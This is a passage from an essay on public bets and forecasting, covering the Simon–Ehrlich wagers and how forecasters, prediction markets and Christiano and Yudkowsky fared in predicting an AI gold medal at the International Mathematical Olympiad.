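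Counting wins can also mislead when the stakes vary. Dimitrov and Shafer, in *The martingale index*, examine records that look good because the risk of a large loss is hidden, often by a bettor who stakes more when losing. Suppose a man bets $1 on a coin toss and doubles his stake after each loss, ending the round when he wins or has lost seven times in a row. On average, he gains $1 in 127 rounds out of 128 and loses $127 in the other. He has no advantage, yet he has an 85% chance of winning his first 20 rounds. A public list of bets should therefore give the stake and odds of each one.

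### What a refusal shows

Supporters of public betting often draw conclusions when someone declines a bet. If a commentator says she is 90% sure of something, a $100 bet at even odds should be worth $80 to her on average. If she turns it down, supporters argue, either she is less sure than she claimed or something is worth more to her than the $80.

The case for betting in a discussion on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias was that, other things equal, people bet more on claims they believe more strongly. Critics replied that strong belief is poor evidence of truth. One cited a suicide bomber, who stakes his life on a religious doctrine.

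Refusal is also much weaker evidence than acceptance, because most people refuse most bets. Suppose 70% of sincere commentators and 90% of exaggerating ones would decline a challenge. If we start out thinking a commentator is equally likely to be either, a refusal raises the chance that she is exaggerating from 50% to only 56%, while an acceptance raises the chance that she is sincere to 75%.

Risk aversion is a reasonable excuse for refusing a bet only when the stakes are large. A Kelly bettor who is 60% sure of a claim gains from an even-odds bet as long as it risks less than about 39% of her wealth, and one who is 90% sure would rather risk nearly all of her wealth than refuse. Risk aversion therefore cannot explain why a professor would turn down a $100 bet, though it could easily explain why somebody would refuse a wager as large as Rootclaim's.

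The same stake also matters more to some people than to others. Henderson remarked that losing $10,000 would have been a rounding error for him and a smaller one for Krugman. According to a reply on Caplan's blog, Bet On It, prestige nearly always matters more than the money. After 1990, for example, another loss would have hurt Ehrlich's reputation less than a first loss would have hurt Simon's. Stakes big enough to outweigh prestige might be more than most people could afford.

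Annan's experience supports another excuse for declining a bet, that the opponent may not pay. If there is a 50% chance of being paid after winning a $10,000 bet at even odds, someone who is 60% sure of her claim loses $1,000 on average by accepting, while someone who is 95% sure gains $4,250. The risk of not being paid therefore deters people who are moderately confident more than those who are nearly certain. Both sides can avoid this risk by giving their stakes to a third party at the start, as the Rootclaim debaters did.

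A contrarian's best excuse for refusing a bet is that it is offered at even odds. Suppose specialists give an idea a 1% chance and a dissenter gives it 20%. If she is right about the odds, the idea deserves far more research than it gets, but she would still be foolish to accept an even bet on it. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that pressure to accept such bets would make intellectuals more conformist, and that a prediction market is less harmful because it pays more for an unlikely idea that turns out to be right. Wegener's imaginary bet in Hanson's paper, at 1-to-4 odds, solves the problem in the same way.

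A bet's terms can misstate the claim in dispute even when the odds are fair. In 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists to bet on any trend in material human welfare. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to worsen by 2004, including temperature, carbon dioxide, rice and wheat grown per person, and firewood per person in poor countries. Simon refused, comparing the offer to being asked to bet on the condition of the track after he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics.

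Bet On It's *Truth Serum* summarises a later study by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak of how this offer would have turned out. Simon would have lost 11 of the 15 bets and won one, with three too uncertain to call. On the measures he said he would prefer, such as life expectancy and food supply, he would have won every bet except the one on skin cancer. Some of the 15 trends were poor measures of decline. For example, firewood per person can fall because people have become rich enough to cook with other fuels.

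Caplan does not count Simon's refusal against him, because anyone can propose terms so one-sided that no sensible person would accept. He thinks a bet matters only because both sides agreed in advance that the measure was fair. He also thinks people argue better when they might have to bet. In Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*, he contrasts Ehrlich's loud predictions of mass starvation with the mild claims Ehrlich was willing to bet on. Sabin is less sure of the benefits, and told Kestenbaum (2014) of NPR that the 1980 bet may have helped reduce environmental debate to a contest between inevitable catastrophe and inevitable progress.

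Ehrlich, meanwhile, ignored Simon's offers to repeat the bet on metals. If he had accepted one for 1990 to 2000, he would have lost again, according to a calculation by the economist Mark Perry that Kiel and colleagues cite. Both men turned down bets they would have lost, which suggests that each had a fair idea of where those particular numbers were heading. Simon, at least, could expect those trends without doubting his larger claim about human welfare.

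## Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, put a disagreement on record without betting money. They published their odds that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which school pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

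AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A Chinese company's model got full marks a year later, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). The early forecasts are now useful mainly for testing who judged the pace of AI well.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted

The forecasts came out of an argument in November 2021. Christiano, a former IMO contestant, at first thought gold was much more than five years away, but he raised his probability after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of them. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits.

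If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given the event twice the probability (0.16/0.08). If no AI won, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, which is a factor of about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). The relative wealth of two Kelly bettors with these probabilities would change by the same factors. Christiano added that readers could reasonably change their minds by less, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

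It is unclear which of them disagreed with the experts. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would take his side, and a commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, but neither cited a survey.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal was less likely than the market price implied. A reader opened a Manifold market on whether an AI would win gold, and another soon bet its price down from 58% to 40%. Someone who put the chance at 16% should have sold at 40, expecting to gain 24 points a share, and would eventually have lost 60. Yudkowsky gave gold a higher chance than Christiano did, but both would have lost points by trading on their published odds. The early price came from a new play-money market, so it isn't strong evidence that the crowd knew better.

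### Proven forecasters and the market

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to a more distinguished group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in the tournament's subjects, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

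The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the gold-level result of July 2025 a 2.3% chance. Domain experts had given it 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reproduces a list of median forecasts for the date of the first AI gold medal, apparently from Metaculus:

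| Forecast made in | Median date |
| --- | --- |
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

Each year without a gold medal should have pushed the forecast date back slightly, but it moved earlier every time. This suggests that forecasters kept underreacting to progress they had already seen, though most of the change came in the first year.

Manifold's price was more erratic. It reached about 69% in July 2024, when Google's AI systems scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal, though they took longer than the rules allow. By early 2025 it was about 85%. It then fell to 45% by 12 July 2025 and to roughly 40% just before the result, even though the companies were close to succeeding.

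The fall made some sense, because time was running out and public models did badly on the new problems. Grok 4, for example, scored 11.9%. But the systems that reached gold were unreleased, and their success surprised even people who worked on them. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that in his first week at the company he had thought gold "really unlikely in 2025".

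### An easy year

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, and Google announced its own two days later. Each company's system solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. IMO coordinators officially graded the solutions from Google DeepMind (2025), while three former medallists graded OpenAI's solutions at the company's request.

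Neither system had points to spare, so the choice of problems mattered. More than 15% of human contestants solved problem 3, the highest share for a third problem in over ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If problem 3 had been as hard as usual, both systems might have missed gold, which would have made the sceptics' forecasts look very good.

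Before the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave Google's AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost entirely because the problems might suit it, in a forecast quoted by *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). He was right about the problems, but OpenAI and Google reached gold with general language models that wrote ordinary prose, whereas AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check.

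Christiano's reasoning was also partly right. In a later statement on Manifold's market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover getting gold in a year with a low threshold. He had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, which ask about counting and arranging things. A language model reached gold anyway, but neither system solved problem 6, the one hard combinatorics problem. That result also supports his 4% forecast for the hardest problem.

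### Which gold medal?

Yudkowsky anticipated a settlement problem in 2021. The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for an AI to win gold, required developers to release their system's code before the contest. He called this "the sort of foolish little real-world obstacle" that can make a correct prediction count as false, and predicted only that "the technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025.

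That wording caused another problem because Christiano's forecast covered only systems built before the contest. He would have said 10% if the deadline for attempting the 2025 problems had been December. Manifold's traders also argued over whether a gold-level score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest counted.

He published detailed rules for conceding. The system would get no partial credit. It could generate many proofs and choose among them, but its developers could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. Such rules matter because, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out, students who might not reliably win bronze could reach gold if they had several days per problem, hints from their team leader, or someone to pick the best of six answers. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose methods the company had not disclosed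 in advance.

Christiano eventually confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and Manifold's market resolved "yes" in December 2025. Other contracts on nearly the same event had different outcomes.

*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a smaller Manifold market, required the system to be available to at least some outsiders and settled as "no" on 29 July. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money contract with about $1 million in trading, used the Grand Challenge and a separate AI maths prize to decide whether an AI had won. Metaculus's *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open after the results, with a median forecast of August 2026.

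| Contract | Extra condition | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Paid "yes" |
| Manifold, smaller market | Some outsiders can use the system | Paid "no" |
| Real-money contract | An AI wins one of two named challenges | "Yes" fell to 0.1 cents |
| Metaculus | The system is open-source | Still open in autumn 2025 |

These conditions could matter more to a trader than any view about AI. A trader in *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, another Manifold market, noticed that real-money prices were at 30% and Manifold's at 70%, and suspected that the terms explained the gap. Anyone who bought the real-money contract at 30 cents because AI was advancing quickly lost nearly all the money they put in, even though they were right about AI. In May 2026, ten months after two systems reached gold-medal scores,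 traders in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* were paying only 60 to 70 cents for "yes".

### The scores

The table scores each forecast on Christiano's version of the question, treating his and Yudkowsky's limits as exact figures.

| Forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if no AI had reached gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Christiano, February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
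| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Yudkowsky, February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Manifold, July 2024 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Manifold, early 2025 | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Manifold, 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

All of the named forecasters and groups did much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. Yudkowsky did best among them, though he too thought gold unlikely. The later Manifold prices reflect two or three more years of news, so they aren't a fair comparison with forecasts from 2022.

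One surprising event is stronger evidence than one close election. If a reader began by thinking 2.3% and 16% equally likely to be the right probability, the gold medal should make her 87% confident in the higher figure. This holds only if she picked the question in advance, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one to happen, and people will talk about that one. Christiano also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he disagreed with most, which made it more likely to be one of Christiano's mistakes.

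### Were superforecasters wrong about AI in general?

The Institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which reduces the bias from picking one memorable event. Besides the Olympiad, the scored questions covered three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

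| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures appear to be the probabilities forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because progress should be faster than her median forecast about half the time. If the four questions were unrelated, she would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But all four depend on how quickly language models improve. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but the four results are equivalent to somewhere between one and four independent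 surprises.

Superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

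In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Superforecasters' skill carried over to new subjects to some extent, since they matched specialists working in their own fields, but it gave them no advantage on AI.

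A likely reason is that expecting little change is usually a good habit. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster with a strong record on such questions may be slow to abandon the habit in a fast-changing field.

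### Did the worried forecasters do better?

The correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives no general support for treating Yudkowsky's better score as evidence for his wider views on AI, which are far more pessimistic than most people's.

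This is a weak test of views about AI in particular, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. A participant who was unusually good at forecasting AI could have lost that advantage on questions such as hydrogen prices. Christiano said in 2022 that an early gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but he did not think it would reveal much about the nature of intelligence.

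Beliefs about the long run do seem to affect short-run forecasts. In a more recent survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that this wasn't inevitable, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

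### Have forecasters caught up?

Superforecasters are no longer always the most cautious group. Participants in a newer panel run by the Institute predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

Even 2028 may turn out to be too late, since the best AI systems had probably drawn level by July 2026. The panel's forecasts haven't yet failed, though, because drawing level is not winning. The forecasts also don't show that superforecasters have become bolder about AI in general, because the subject was forecasting, their own specialty. In the 2022 tournament too, specialists expected faster progress in their own fields than other people did.
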